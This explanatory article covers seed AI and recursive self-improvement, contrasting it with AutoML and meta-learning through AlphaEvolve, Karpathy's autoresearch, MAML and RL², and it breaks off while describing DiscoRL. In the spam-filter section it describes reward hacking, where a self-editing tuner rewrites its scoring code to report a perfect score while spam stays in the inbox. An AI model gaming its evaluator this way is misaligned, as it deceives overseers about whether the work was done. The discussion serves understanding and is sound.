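# Seed AI: self-improving agents and how they differ from meta-learning

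## What a seed AI is, and how it differs from learning and meta-learning

A seed AI is an artificial intelligence that understands its own workings well enough to rewrite them, and that gets better at rewriting them as it goes. The concept comes from work on artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the breadth of human thought), and it underlies many arguments about whether AI progress could one day continue without human engineers. No known system has the whole design, but parts of it exist. Some programs search for better learning algorithms, some agents edit their own code, and some companies use their models to help build the next ones.

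In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of 1,250 recent papers, the term "self-improvement" covers a model revising an answer, a model training on data it generated, an agent rewriting its own program and a system carrying out AI research. These processes differ in how they affect later tasks, since revising an answer may have no effect on the next task, whereas an agent that rewrites its program uses the new version for it.

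### Where the term comes from

Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), defined a seed AI as "an AI designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". The paper first appeared online as a draft and was printed in Goertzel and Pennachin's collection *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007) with the definition unchanged. Self-improvement is recursive when the changed system makes the next change. Current usage is close to this. Under the definition in *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026), the system must take part in modifying itself, keep the modifications, and use the revised version both for its work and for further improvement.

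The term is a few years older than the definition. In a mailing-list post of 7 September 1998, Yudkowsky announced a temporary, half-finished version of a web document called "Coding a Transhuman AI". One of its alternative titles was "The Art of Seed AIs", and its table of contents listed a section called "Seed AIs". This appears to be the earliest dated use of the term. In a post of 24 November 1999, he wrote that he had invented it. He explained that a seed AI would redesign itself to be more intelligent, then use its new intelligence to redesign itself again, until it reached the limits of its hardware or could build new infrastructure with nanotechnology. Two days later he acknowledged that artificial life researchers might have come up with the same term for something quite different. Version 2.0a of the document followed on 18 May 2000.

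Computer scientists have dreamed of software that improves itself since the field began, as Yampolskiy (2015) notes in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that machines able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion".

Some later writers use the term more narrowly. The entry on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI and rationality, describes a general intelligence that rewrites its own source code "without human intervention" and probably starts with minimal intelligence. Yudkowsky's 2002 definition requires neither, so a system that still depends on its programmers can be a seed AI. In his account of how a seed AI would develop, human programmers do most of the work for a long time, and he insisted that a program with almost no intelligence would make no progress.

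### The improver and what it works on

Many things improve at an increasing rate without redesigning themselves. To distinguish these from a seed AI, Yudkowsky divided a self-improving process into an improver, which makes and selects the changes, and a content base, the store of material it works on.

In human evolution, the improver is natural selection and the content base is the gene pool of the hominid line. Adaptations for intelligence and language made further adaptations possible and increased selection pressure for both traits, so development sped up, but natural selection itself did not improve. In human culture, the improver is the brain and the content base is knowledge. Existing knowledge makes it easier to learn more, and knowledge has grown roughly exponentially while brains have stayed much the same. Yudkowsky called both processes weak self-improvement because all the positive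 feedback takes place within the content base and none of it changes the improver.

Yudkowsky expected a seed AI to show strong self-improvement, in which the content base includes the AI's own design. Improving the content base can therefore also make the AI more intelligent when it makes the next change. Once the AI has improved one of its components, that component is partly its own work, and anything that later makes the AI smarter may let it improve the component again. Yudkowsky expected little from this at first. If the AI has reworked only a few small parts of itself, the second round of gains will be small compared with what the programmers contribute, and it may not lead to a third.

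He also warned against assuming that AI would follow the same growth curve as culture. Culture grew exponentially under an improver that was powerful from the start and stayed constant, whereas a seed AI would begin with a very weak improver whose strength then changes. Its growth could therefore be slower than exponential in the early stages and faster in the later ones.

Yudkowsky distinguished weak from strong self-improvement in a mailing-list exchange in February 2002 with Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and later co-editor of the 2007 book. Goertzel had described several ways a mind might modify itself. An ordinary human brain has fixed low-level learning mechanisms, but the high-level methods that rely on them change with experience, as when a student works out a better way of studying. Goertzel contrasted this with a brain that could acquire new neurotransmitters and one that could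 rebuild itself molecule by molecule. In a reply on 27 February, Yudkowsky classed the ordinary brain as weakly self-improving and the two imaginary brains as strongly self-improving. He glossed weak self-improvement as "learning processes". By this standard, even very sophisticated learning to learn is weak self-improvement if the low-level mechanisms stay fixed.

Christian Szegedy questioned this line in the same thread. He pointed out that nearly all reasonably complex systems can compute the same things, so a brain with fixed low-level machinery could in principle host any learning method. The kinds of self-modification would then differ only in efficiency. Showing such a difference would require naming some tasks, choosing a measure and demonstrating a gap, and Szegedy doubted that anyone had done so. Goertzel moved partly toward this view in his essay *Intelligence, Mind and Self-Modification*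 (2002), written the following month. He compared a person who learns a new way of thinking with one who gets an implanted chip for fast arithmetic, and found no clean break between them. The difference, he wrote, "seems to be mainly one of extent". He still thought that depth matters. He pictured a stack with hardware at the bottom, then the operating system, the programming language, the AI program and, at the top, the parts of that program that are easy to change. In his view, changes lower down tend to produce bigger changes above, and a finite system that never changes its basic components will reach a limit.

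Szegedy's objection seems right as far as it goes. Access to its own code does not by itself make a program better at making improvements, so in practice someone has to measure whether it does.

### Models, weights and scaffolds

In present-day AI, a model is a program, usually a neural network, that turns an input into an output, such as a photograph into a label or the start of a text into its continuation. What it does depends on its weights, the numbers inside the network. A large model has many billions of them. Training sets the weights by running the model on examples, measuring the error and nudging each weight in the direction that reduces it. Engineers call a model frozen when its weights no longer change.

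A scaffold is the ordinary code, prompts, tools and memory around a model that turn it into an agent, a program that takes a series of actions toward a goal. Many papers call it a "harness" instead. The scaffold is text that a language model can read and edit in minutes, while retraining a large model takes a great deal of computing power, so many self-modifying agents rewrite their scaffolds and leave the model's weights unchanged.

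The 2002 distinction between weak and strong self-improvement doesn't fit such agents well. An agent that rewrites its scaffold is modifying its own source code, which Yudkowsky counted as strong. But most of its intelligence lies in weights that never change, so it also resembles Goertzel's ordinary brain, which adds new methods on top of fixed machinery. Saying which layer changed is more informative than calling the agent weak or strong.

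Automated machine learning (AutoML) and meta-learning are methods for improving how a system learns, and they fall between plain training and self-rewriting. AutoML makes choices that people would otherwise make before training begins. According to *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), it searches over network designs, training pipelines, hyperparameters (settings that training itself does not adjust, such as the size of each training step) and, in some work, whole learning algorithms. Meta-learning uses experience of many tasks to improve a learning procedure, so that the next task needs less data. In both methods, an inner loop learns a task and an outer loop changes how the inner loop learns.

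In their standard forms, the outer loop never changes. A comparison in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists what stays fixed in each method: the learning rule in reinforcement learning (training by reward), the rule that updates the learner in meta-learning, and the search rule in AutoML. For example, MAML, a well-known meta-learning method, learns good starting weights for a network through a procedure its designers specified. In the words of *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, "learning reaches the procedure but not the process that produces it".

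### A spam filter at every level

A spam filter can give every word a weight, starting at zero. A message's score s is the sum of the weights of its words, and the filter estimates the probability that the message is spam as p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). When the user marks a message as spam (y = 1) or as wanted (y = 0), the filter changes the weight of each word in it by α(y − p), where α is the learning rate.

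Suppose the first message contains the word "prize" and the user marks it as spam. All weights are zero, so s = 0 and p = 0.5. With α = 0.1, the weight of "prize" rises by 0.05. If the next message contains "prize" and no other word from the first message, the filter will give it a spam probability of about 51%. With α = 2, the weight rises by 1 and the probability is 73%. A higher rate makes the filter learn faster, but too high a rate makes it overreact to a single message. In both cases the filter learns by a rule and at a rate that its programmer chose.

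A tuner can choose the filter's learning rate. It trains copies of the filter at several rates, tests each copy on 1,000 labelled messages that no copy trained on, and keeps the rate whose copy makes the fewest mistakes. This is a simple form of AutoML. If the tuner works across many users' mailboxes and also learns starting weights, so that a new user's filter already counts "prize" as a sign of spam, it is doing meta-learning. The tuner's own procedure for trying, comparing and keeping settings stays exactly as its programmer wrote it, however many mailboxes it processes.

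Finally, suppose the tuner can edit its own program and adds a line that abandons any trial doing badly after the first 100 messages. It can now try more rates in the same computing time, and this faster tuner, rather than the original, will make the next edit.

The new tuner may not have improved, however. Low learning rates look bad early but may do well later, so a tuner that drops candidates after 100 messages could be discarding the best ones. To find out, one would give the old and new tuners equal computing time on mailboxes that neither has seen, then compare the filters they produce. If the new tuner's filters are better, it has become better at producing improvements, which is a second-order gain. The quality of the filter currently in use would not be enough evidence, since a mediocre tuner can also find a good filter by chance.

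| Version | What changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter with hand-written rules | Nothing | Everything |
| Filter that learns | Word weights | Update rule, learning rate |
| Tuner for one mailbox (AutoML) | Word weights, learning rate | The tuner's search |
| Tuner across many mailboxes (meta-learning) | Also the starting weights | The tuner's outer procedure |
| Tuner that rewrites itself | Also the tuner's own code | The scoring code and test messages, if the tuner cannot edit them |

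The condition in the last row matters because a tuner with access to its scoring code could record every message as correctly sorted and get a perfect score while leaving spam in the inbox. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means raising the measured score without achieving what the score was meant to measure.

### The same contrast in symbols

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Gödel Agent*, wrote the difference as a pair of formulas. For a system with a fixed improver:

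π(t+1) = I(π(t), r(t)), where r(t) = U(E, π(t))

Here π is the policy, meaning whatever the system does when given a task, and t counts the rounds. E is the environment, U is the function that scores the policy in E, and r is the score. I is the rule that takes the old policy and its score and returns a new policy. In the spam example, π is the filter together with its learning rate, U is its accuracy on the 1,000 test messages, and I is the tuner. The rule I has no t because it is the same in every round.

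Yin and colleagues use this formula for agents optimized by meta-learning, but it also covers the plain learning filter, where I is the update rule for the filter's word weights. In meta-learning in the usual sense, π itself contains a way of learning.

For a self-referential system, one that can modify the part of itself that does the modifying, the formula becomes:

π(t+1), I(t+1) = I(t)(π(t), I(t), r(t), g)

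The rule now has a time index. It takes itself, the policy, the score and a stated goal g as inputs, and returns a new policy and a new rule.

Yin and colleagues describe their agent as able to improve itself "without any limitation", but in their formula the environment E, the scoring function U and the goal g still have no index, which means they don't change. In practice, the language model that proposes the edits doesn't change either. The agent reads its own code in the computer's working memory and overwrites it while running. The version they built for fair comparison, which used the older model GPT-3.5, scored 64.2% on a multilingual test of school mathematics. Meta Agent Search, which designs agents by a fixed search, scored 53.4%. On three other tests the lead was 1.5 points or less. These scores measure how well the agents solve problems, so they don't show whether the agent's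 final rule I was any better at improving agents than the rule it started with.

### Intelligence has to come first

In the passage that defines the term, Yudkowsky wrote that a seed AI becomes useful only once it has some intelligence to apply. It is "not a workaround that avoids the challenge of general intelligence," although people sometimes take the seed metaphor to mean that one could plant something simple and let it grow into a mind. To improve a design, the AI has to understand it, and the weaker the AI, the smaller the pieces it can understand. A young seed AI would have to concentrate on small parts of itself, with clear measures of success that the programmers supply. A program without significant intelligence would remain an optimizing compiler, a tool that makes code run faster without changing what the code does.

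His estimates fit this view. In a post of 19 February 2002, he guessed that building general intelligence would take 80% of the effort, making it self-improving 10%, and making it "Friendly", his word for safe and benevolent, the other 10%. The first milestones he set for seed AI, in *Milestones for GISAI* (2001), required the parts of the mind to work separately, and then together to produce a single thought that the programmers had scripted. These milestones involved no self-rewriting.

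Goertzel reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. He argued that with almost unlimited computing power, AI would take only a few hundred lines of code. A "metaprogram" would go through every program up to some enormous length and run the one that would have served its goals best in the past. This is infeasible on real computers, so the metaprogram has to do better than exhaustive search, and the program it modifies must already be good enough for the metaprogram to learn something useful from it.

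In a footnote to the printed chapter, Yudkowsky argued that a mind can improve itself by working on its subsystems one at a time, each of which is far simpler than the whole. It never has to take on "improve yourself" as a single task. He was answering people who had long objected that self-improvement is circular and therefore impossible, and he replied that they were treating intelligence as indivisible.

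He also conceded that general intelligence might not be strictly necessary, because evolution produced human beings without having any, but he thought it the best strategy. In a later essay, *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he criticized his thinking from this period, writing that he had still been looking to the human brain for inspiration while believing he was writing about AI. That criticism applies to his blueprint for a mind, but the distinction between weak and strong self-improvement does not depend on the blueprint. The claim about order has held up reasonably well. In systems like the Gödel Agent, ordinary training had produced a model able to write code before anyone asked it to edit itself.

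### From programmers to the AI

Between a tool that tidies code and an AI that runs its own development, Yudkowsky saw a gradual handover. He described four stages and named two more as the obvious successors:

1. The AI makes optimizations of the kind a compiler makes. A programmer with the AI gets no further than a programmer with a compiler.
2. The AI understands a handful of its components and can improve them. Its work is a sign of progress but does not noticeably speed up the project.
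3. The AI does a significant part of the work, while nearly all overall progress still comes from the creativity of the programmers.
4. The AI and the programmers make roughly the same kinds of improvement, but the programmers are better at it, or have more working time because there are many of them or the AI is slow.
5. The AI contributes about as much as the programmers.
6. The AI contributes more.

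The third stage is easy to misjudge from outside. An AI at this stage may write much of the code, and the project may even depend on it, without the AI driving progress. The share of code that AI writes therefore doesn't show whether a project is at the third stage, the fourth, or even the sixth.

Yudkowsky kept this scale separate from three others. The first grades overall intelligence, from a tool that learns at most one domain to a mind that is basically similar to a human's but substantially inferior. The second grades how well the AI understands its own code. Near the bottom, it would recognize that two ways of storing the same list serve the same purpose. At the top, it could trace how a general idea of intelligence leads to particular lines of its program, and invent a new process that fits in. The third grades how quickly the AI runs out of improvements. A set of fixed routines exhausts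 its opportunities and stops. A search can find more, but each further step takes exponentially more computing. An AI that is a better programmer can always see small improvements but needs people to open up new areas for improvement. Only an AI at the top of the scale sometimes opens up such areas through its own changes. Forecasts of rapid growth differ on whether each improvement would reveal enough further ones to keep the process going.

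### Four questions for any self-improving system

In *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) the defining question about recursive self-improvement is whether a change that the system keeps alters the way the next improvement comes about. An improver has several parts, however. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) separates the functions that propose, evaluate, select and retain changes, and points out that a system may open some of these to revision while others stay closed. With Szegedy's demand for measurement added, four questions cover the ground:

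1. What can the system change?
2. What stays fixed?
3. What decides that a change is kept?
4. Did anyone test the changed system as an improver?

The first two questions need a separate answer for each layer, namely the weights, the scaffold, the learning rule, and the improver's code. "It rewrites itself" is too coarse a description when the underlying model is frozen, because the weights don't change.

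The third concerns the evaluator, which can be a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks), another model or a human reviewer. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, instead requires a mathematical proof that a change is worth making. If the evaluator makes systematic errors, the system will accumulate changes that exploit them. If the system can edit the evaluator, a higher score is no longer reliable evidence of improvement.

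The fourth takes the most work to answer because it requires comparing improvers. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* describes the basic form of the comparison, in which the revised component guides one of two matched learners and the original guides the other, to see which learns better. The tasks should be held out, meaning they played no part in choosing the revision, and both learners should get the same computing budget. This test is needed because task scores can rise even when the new improver is no better than the one it replaced, or is worse.

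## Automated machine learning: searching for algorithms with a fixed search

AutoML programs already design learning algorithms, some of which outperform handwritten ones. Unlike a seed AI, an AutoML program usually doesn't change its own search procedure.

For years, AutoML mostly arranged parts that experts had designed. An architecture search, for example, chose how to stack ready-made neural network layers. People had already decided that the result would be a neural network and that it would learn by backpropagation, the standard method for working out how much each weight contributed to an error. In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) tried to remove most of those decisions. Their program at Google searched for complete learning algorithms built from little more than high-school mathematics.

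### Evolving a learning algorithm from an empty program

In AutoML-Zero, a candidate algorithm is a short program with three functions that share a small memory. Setup prepares the memory, for instance by setting starting weights. Predict takes an example, such as a tiny picture, and outputs a number as its answer. Learn then uses the correct answer to adjust the memory. Each function is a list of simple instructions, such as multiplying a vector by a number. AutoML-Zero allows 65 operations and excludes derivatives and anything specific to machine learning.

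To score a program, the system runs Setup once and then alternates Predict and Learn over the training examples. It then runs Predict alone on fresh examples and measures the error. The program's score is its median accuracy across several small tasks.

The search begins with a population of empty programs. In each cycle, it picks ten programs at random, copies the best of them, usually makes a random change to the copy, adds it to the population and deletes the oldest member. A change can insert or remove an instruction, scramble a whole function, or alter one detail of an instruction, such as the memory address it reads.

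Good programs are rare in this space. For linear regression, one of the simplest learning tasks, only one random program in ten million matched a hand-designed method, even after the researchers had narrowed the choice of operations. The search therefore has to test programs quickly. The programs are scored on how well they tell apart two classes of images, with each image shrunk to between 8 and 256 numbers, so a single processor core can test thousands of programs a second.

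In an early experiment, Real and colleagues generated data with a small neural network and had the search reproduce its behavior. When there was only one task, the search copied the network's weights into the program. With 100 tasks, each needing different weights, that shortcut no longer worked, and the search found backpropagation. The researchers had made the search easier by supplying only the operations such a network needs and by fixing the length of each function.

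They removed that help in the main experiments, which used real images and a much longer list of operations. In 13 of 20 runs, the resulting algorithm beat a hand-designed two-layer network on pairs of image classes that the search had not used. The best algorithm scored 84.1% on full-size images, compared with 82.2% for the network, although the researchers used as much computing to tune the network as to find and tune the algorithm. The algorithm also beat the network on three other image collections. Its code contained several techniques that researchers already knew, including adding noise to the input, rescaling each weight update to a standard size and averaging the weights over training.

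The search also adapted to the conditions of the task. When it started from a working network and the researchers allowed only 10 passes through the training data, a learning rate that shrinks over time appeared in all 30 runs. With 100 passes, it appeared in 3 of 30, a difference too large for a lucky mutation to explain.

AutoML-Zero changed far more than the usual AutoML system because it could also revise the update rule. But the ways of mutating a program, the rule for choosing parents and the scoring tasks stayed as the researchers had written them. The evolved program could not have helped improve these, because it learns to classify images and cannot read a program or propose an edit. Real and colleagues cited work from the 1980s by Douglas Lenat and Jürgen Schmidhuber on self-improving programs, and wrote that they had "dropped the self-reflexivity requirement".

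### AlphaEvolve: a language model writes the edits

Random changes to code are nearly always useless. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, kept the evolutionary loop but had a language model write the changes. To use AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind built, a person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes an evaluation function that runs any candidate and returns its scores. The system then repeats these steps:

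1. It draws a parent program from a database of earlier attempts, with a few others as inspiration.
2. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and any background material from the user.
3. A language model proposes an edit, giving the lines to find and the lines to put in their place.
4. The system applies the edit and runs the evaluation function. It can run easy tests first and drop weak candidates early.
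5. It adds the new program and its scores to the database, which preserves a variety of good programs so that the search does not settle on one design too soon.

The 2025 version of AlphaEvolve used two of Google's Gemini models, a fast one to generate many proposals and a stronger one to occasionally suggest better ones. Because the models understand code, AlphaEvolve needed only thousands of proposals, where its predecessor, FunSearch, used millions. It could therefore spend around 100 hours of computing evaluating a single candidate.

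Sometimes the algorithm found is itself a search program. In its work on open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve often evolved programs that had a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best solution so far. Early programs were good at making large gains from a poor start, and later ones at refining a solution that was already close to the best. AlphaEvolve used a similar approach to find a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the previous best method of this kind took 49. The evolved programs improve solutions to specific problems, such as arranging spheres or multiplying matrices, but do not edit AlphaEvolve itself.

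Most of AlphaEvolve stays fixed during a run, including the weights of its language models, the database's selection rule and the evaluation function. The exception is part of the prompt, a set of instructions that the model writes for itself and the system evolves in a separate database. When Novikov and colleagues switched this feature off, AlphaEvolve did worse at finding matrix multiplication methods, so changing this small part of the improver was useful. They made the comparison on only one type of problem, so it doesn't show whether instructions evolved for one problem would help with another.

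People still decide what counts as better. The user typically provides the evaluator, according to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), and writing a good one can be hard. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, describes experts who spent many months uncovering hidden constraints and adjusting goals until the system produced valid solutions. Similarly, the software company JetBrains, a customer, wrote in a testimonial that InfoQ (2026) reprinted that engineers "still own the benchmark, review, and release decision".

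### What AlphaEvolve improved at Google

One of the first practical targets was the software that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centers. A machine that has run out of memory cannot accept more work, even if its processors are idle. AlphaEvolve evolved the function that ranks machines for each job. If c is the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and m is the share of its free memory, the machine's score is:

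−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

A higher score is better. A machine where the job would take 20% of both resources scores −2.4. A machine where it would take 10% of the processors and 40% of the memory scores −4.75, because the last two terms penalize imbalance. Google tested the function in a simulator and on recent workloads that the search had not used, then installed it everywhere. It recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity, which would otherwise be idle.

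AlphaEvolve's most relevant result for self-improvement is a speedup of a kernel used to train Gemini. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a chip, and this one multiplies very large matrices by cutting them into tiles. The best tile size depends on the hardware and the shape of the matrices. AlphaEvolve searched for a rule that sets the tile size, timing each candidate on real chips. Half of the matrix shapes Google had collected guided the search, and the other half was held out for testing. The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the experts' rule did and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The search took days, whereas engineers would have needed several months.

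AlphaEvolve also sped up an attention kernel by 32%, but that kernel is used to run finished models, not to train them. AlphaEvolve found some unnecessary bits to remove from a circuit for Google's AI chips, and other design software independently found the same improvement.

Google has since used the system much more widely. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update published a year after the paper, describes it as a regular tool in the design of the next AI chips. In two days, the system found better rules for managing cached data, which had previously taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. The update gives no newer figure for Gemini's own training.

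### Does faster Gemini training close the loop?

Novikov and colleagues present the kernel result as a novel case of Gemini optimizing its own training process. In their view, a faster kernel could shorten training, which could lead to a better Gemini and then a better AlphaEvolve. The last step is supported by good evidence, since AlphaEvolve found worse solutions when it used only a small model.

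The link between faster training and a better Gemini is much weaker. The tiling rule changes how a chip divides up a multiplication, but not the answer. If Google trained the same model on the same data with the old kernel and the new one, the two versions would be essentially the same, including at writing code. The kernel only saves time, and people decide how to use that time. They might train the next model slightly longer, run a few more experiments or use the time for something else. They also choose the model's design and data, and decide when AlphaEvolve switches to a newer version.

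Improving a product is therefore different from using that product to improve the improver. Suppose the spam-filter tuner from the previous section found a way to make its computer run faster. This product would help it try more learning rates per hour, but it would still choose among them in the same way. AlphaEvolve's savings similarly let it work with fewer resources without making it any better at choosing what to try.

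Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) make the general point more strongly in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, writing that such systems make their products more efficient while "the efficiency of the research process producing them remains fixed". This isn't quite true of AlphaEvolve, because cheaper computing also makes its own searches cheaper, though it isn't clear how much this matters.

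Training gets cheaper every year anyway, which gives a standard of comparison. METR (2026), an organization that measures what AI agents can do, cites two analyses of progress since OpenAI trained the language model GPT-2 in 2019. Both found that the efficiency of training had risen by a factor of about 1.6 to 1.7 a year, counted in arithmetic operations. If g is the yearly factor and s the fraction of training time that a change saves, the change is worth this many years of ordinary progress:

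t = ln(1/(1 − s)) / ln g

With s = 0.01 and g = 1.65, t is 0.02 years, or about a week. The researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), has estimated that the cost of training a model to GPT-2's level falls by a factor of 2.5 a year. At that rate, which includes the effect of cheaper hardware, the 1% saving equals four days of progress.

These comparisons are rough, because GPT-2 is much smaller than Gemini and the first estimate counts reductions in arithmetic, whereas the new kernel does the same arithmetic faster. Correcting for these differences is unlikely to change the estimate from a week to a year. AlphaEvolve would need to find about fifty such savings every year to match the ordinary pace, and progress would accelerate only if each generation found more savings than the last.

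It would also be hard to detect the kernel's effect on AlphaEvolve. Running AlphaEvolve with an old and a new Gemini, on the same problems and with the same budget, would show which model is the better improver, but most of the difference would come from other changes Google's researchers had made between the two models. Isolating the kernel's effect would require comparing two otherwise identical models, one with about 1% more training, and the difference would probably be too small to measure.

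Novikov and colleagues described the gains as moderate and the feedback loops as taking months, which seems fair. For later work, they proposed a more direct route, in which Google would train the next Gemini to do on its own what the current one can do only with AlphaEvolve's help. The results of the search would then go into the model's weights, and the next AlphaEvolve would probably benefit.

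### Karpathy's loop

In March 2026, Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, published *autoresearch*, a version of the same idea that runs on a single graphics processor. Karpathy (2026) explains that only three files matter. The first prepares the data and measures the results, and it never changes. The second trains a small language model, and a coding agent may rewrite anything in it, from the model's design to its learning rate. The third contains the agent's instructions, which a person edits.

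The agent changes the training script, trains the model for exactly five minutes and measures its error on text held back from training. It keeps the edit if the error falls and discards it otherwise. The error is measured in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text using the model's predictions, so better predictions give a lower error. At about 12 experiments an hour, the agent can run around 100 overnight.

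Kahn (2026) reported in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* that Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. When Karpathy applied all 20 to a somewhat larger model, it trained 11% faster. This speedup is better evidence than the falling error, because anyone who tries 700 changes against the same test will find some that look good by luck.

At the rate of 2.5 times a year, an 11% gain equals roughly six weeks of progress, which is impressive for two days' work. But people had recently been improving the same kind of code much faster than that. Karpathy maintains a leaderboard for *nanochat*, the project he derived the training script from. Between 29 January and 4 March 2026, the time to train a model to GPT-2's level fell by a third, from 3.04 hours to 2.02. Most of the drop came from switching training datasets, which cut the time by 27%. The agent could not have made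 that change, because the data is in the file it may not edit.

Kahn pointed out that this was not quite self-improvement, because the agent was tuning a different and much smaller model. The loop has even less feedback than AlphaEvolve's, because the small model never becomes part of Karpathy's agent, whereas Google's kernel helps to train Gemini's successors. Karpathy expects all the leading AI companies to run such loops on their own models, and the results could then reach later agents.

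Some critics said he had merely rediscovered AutoML. He replied that neural architecture search, an older AutoML method for designing networks, was "totally useless by comparison", because his agent can write any code, learn from earlier experiments and look things up on the internet. His agent's search is far stronger, but the critics are right that it has the same structure, because an agent with fixed weights and instructions proposes changes and a fixed test determines which ones to keep.

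Other developers use grander terms for a similar arrangement. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes its system as a step toward recursive self-improvement, but states that the language model and outer improvement procedure remain fixed.

A fixed improver can still achieve a lot. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, people compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and each record builds on the one before. METR counted 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, which together cut the time from 45 minutes to under a minute and a half, a 31-fold gain. An AI agent shares credit with a person for four of them. METR rated those four as shallow or moderate in depth, but changes of that depth, nearly all of them by people, account for about 21-fold of the total gain. One of the agents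 noticed that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months. Four records are too few to tell whether agents have shallower ideas than people, and METR does not know how many failed attempts preceded them or how closely people directed the work.

The improver itself could change in Karpathy's design if its file of instructions were revised. He describes the file as a kind of code for running a research organization, and suggests revising it over time to find the version that makes research go fastest. In the design he published, a person revises the instructions. An agent could do this too, though someone would still have to test its new instructions against the old ones.

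## Meta-learning: learning rules discovered by machine

AutoML-Zero found its learning algorithms by mutating programs and keeping the good ones, whereas meta-learning usually relies on training. The system practices on some tasks and carries what it learned to a new one. This can be a good starting point, a learning process that runs inside a neural network, or an update rule, which determines how a learner's weights change. Update rules matter most for self-improvement because inventing them has long been a job for AI researchers.

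### A better starting point

Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced MAML, which looks for starting weights from which a network needs only a few training steps to learn a new task. These steps use gradient descent, the ordinary training method described earlier. If θ stands for the starting weights and Lᵢ for the error on task i, one step on that task gives:

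θᵢ′ = θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ)

Here ∇Lᵢ is the slope of the error and α is the step size. This is the inner loop. The outer loop looks for the starting weights that make the total error as small as possible after the step:

minimize over θ: Σᵢ Lᵢ(θᵢ′)

It does this by gradient descent too, with its own step size β.

Suppose there are only one weight and two tasks. On task A the error is θ², so the best value is 0. On task B it is 4(θ − 10)², so the best value is 10. With α = 0.1, one step on A covers a fifth of the distance to the best value, while one step on B covers four-fifths because the error is steeper. Ordinary training on both tasks at once would settle on θ = 8, which has the lowest total error before any further learning, whereas MAML settles on θ = 2.

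| Starting weight | Total error before the step | Total error after the step |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (ordinary training) | 80 | 41.6 |
| 2 (MAML) | 260 | 12.8 |

Starting from 2, the learner is already close to the answer on A, where it learns slowly, and one large step takes it most of the way to the answer on B. If the outer loop begins at θ = 8 with β = 0.5, it moves θ to 3.2, then 2.24, then 2.05. In a real network, θ is the full set of weights, and the outer loop uses fresh examples to measure the error after the step.

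The MAML start is more than three times worse before learning and more than three times better after it, so a system's current performance can be a poor guide to how well it will learn. But the system still learns by the gradient step that its designers chose.

### Learning inside a frozen network

In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) moved the learning into a recurrent network, whose memory is a list of numbers, called the hidden state, that it passes from each step to the next. At every step, the network receives its last action and the resulting reward along with the new observation. The hidden state carries over between several consecutive episodes of the same game and resets when a new game begins. The outer loop, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, adjusts the weights to raise the total reward over all the episodes of a game, so spending the first one finding out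 how the game works can be worthwhile.

After this training, the network will get better at a game it has never seen even if its weights stay frozen, because its hidden state records what it has tried and what happened. Large language models do something similar when they pick up a pattern from examples in a prompt.

Duan and colleagues tested the method on slot machines with unknown odds, where the player must divide a limited number of pulls between trying new machines and playing the best one so far. With 10 machines and 100 pulls, the network won 83.5 times on average. The Gittins index, a classic method that is optimal for a closely related problem, won 82.8 times, and random play won 49.9. With 50 machines and 500 pulls, the network won 438.9 times and the Gittins index 463.7. To find out why the network fell behind, Duan and colleagues trained an identical network to imitate the Gittins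 method, and it played just as well as the original. The network could therefore represent a better algorithm than the one it had learned, but the outer loop had failed to find it. RL² cannot fix this itself, because nothing the network learns affects the outer loop.

### An update rule that a network computes

The spam filter described earlier changes a word's weight by α(y − p), which moves its prediction p toward the correct label y. An agent learning a game has no correct labels, so its update rule must build targets from the rewards. In DQN, a well-known 2015 algorithm, the agent estimates how much future reward each action will bring. The target for that estimate is the reward just received plus the agent's estimate for the next situation. Researchers have proposed many such rules over the decades.

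A second network can compute the targets instead. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) introduced LPG, a rule of this kind trained on simple environments such as small grid worlds. Agents that used LPG outscored people on 14 Atari games but did worse overall than agents that used A2C, a standard hand-designed algorithm.

Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), in *disco rl*, the web page for their article in *Nature*, describe a much larger version from Google DeepMind called DiscoRL. Each agent has a policy π, which gives the probability of every action. It also produces two lists of numbers, y about the current situation and z about each possible action, and nobody tells it what these should mean. A meta-network takes in a short stretch of play, including the agent's outputs and rewards, and returns a target for each output, written π̂, ŷ and ẑ. It works through the stretch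 from the end to the beginning, so the target for one moment can depend on what happened next. The agent then changes its weights to reduce this loss, averaged over its experience:

L = D(π̂, π) + D(ŷ, y) + D(ẑ, z) + L_aux

D measures how far an output is from its target. L_aux covers a few other predictions whose meaning the researchers did define, such as the value of an action.

At the start, the meta-network's weights η are random, so its targets are useless. Training improves them as follows:

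1. A large population of agents plays, each in its own environment, and all of them learn from the same meta-network.
2. After several updates, the system measures how much reward the agents now earn.
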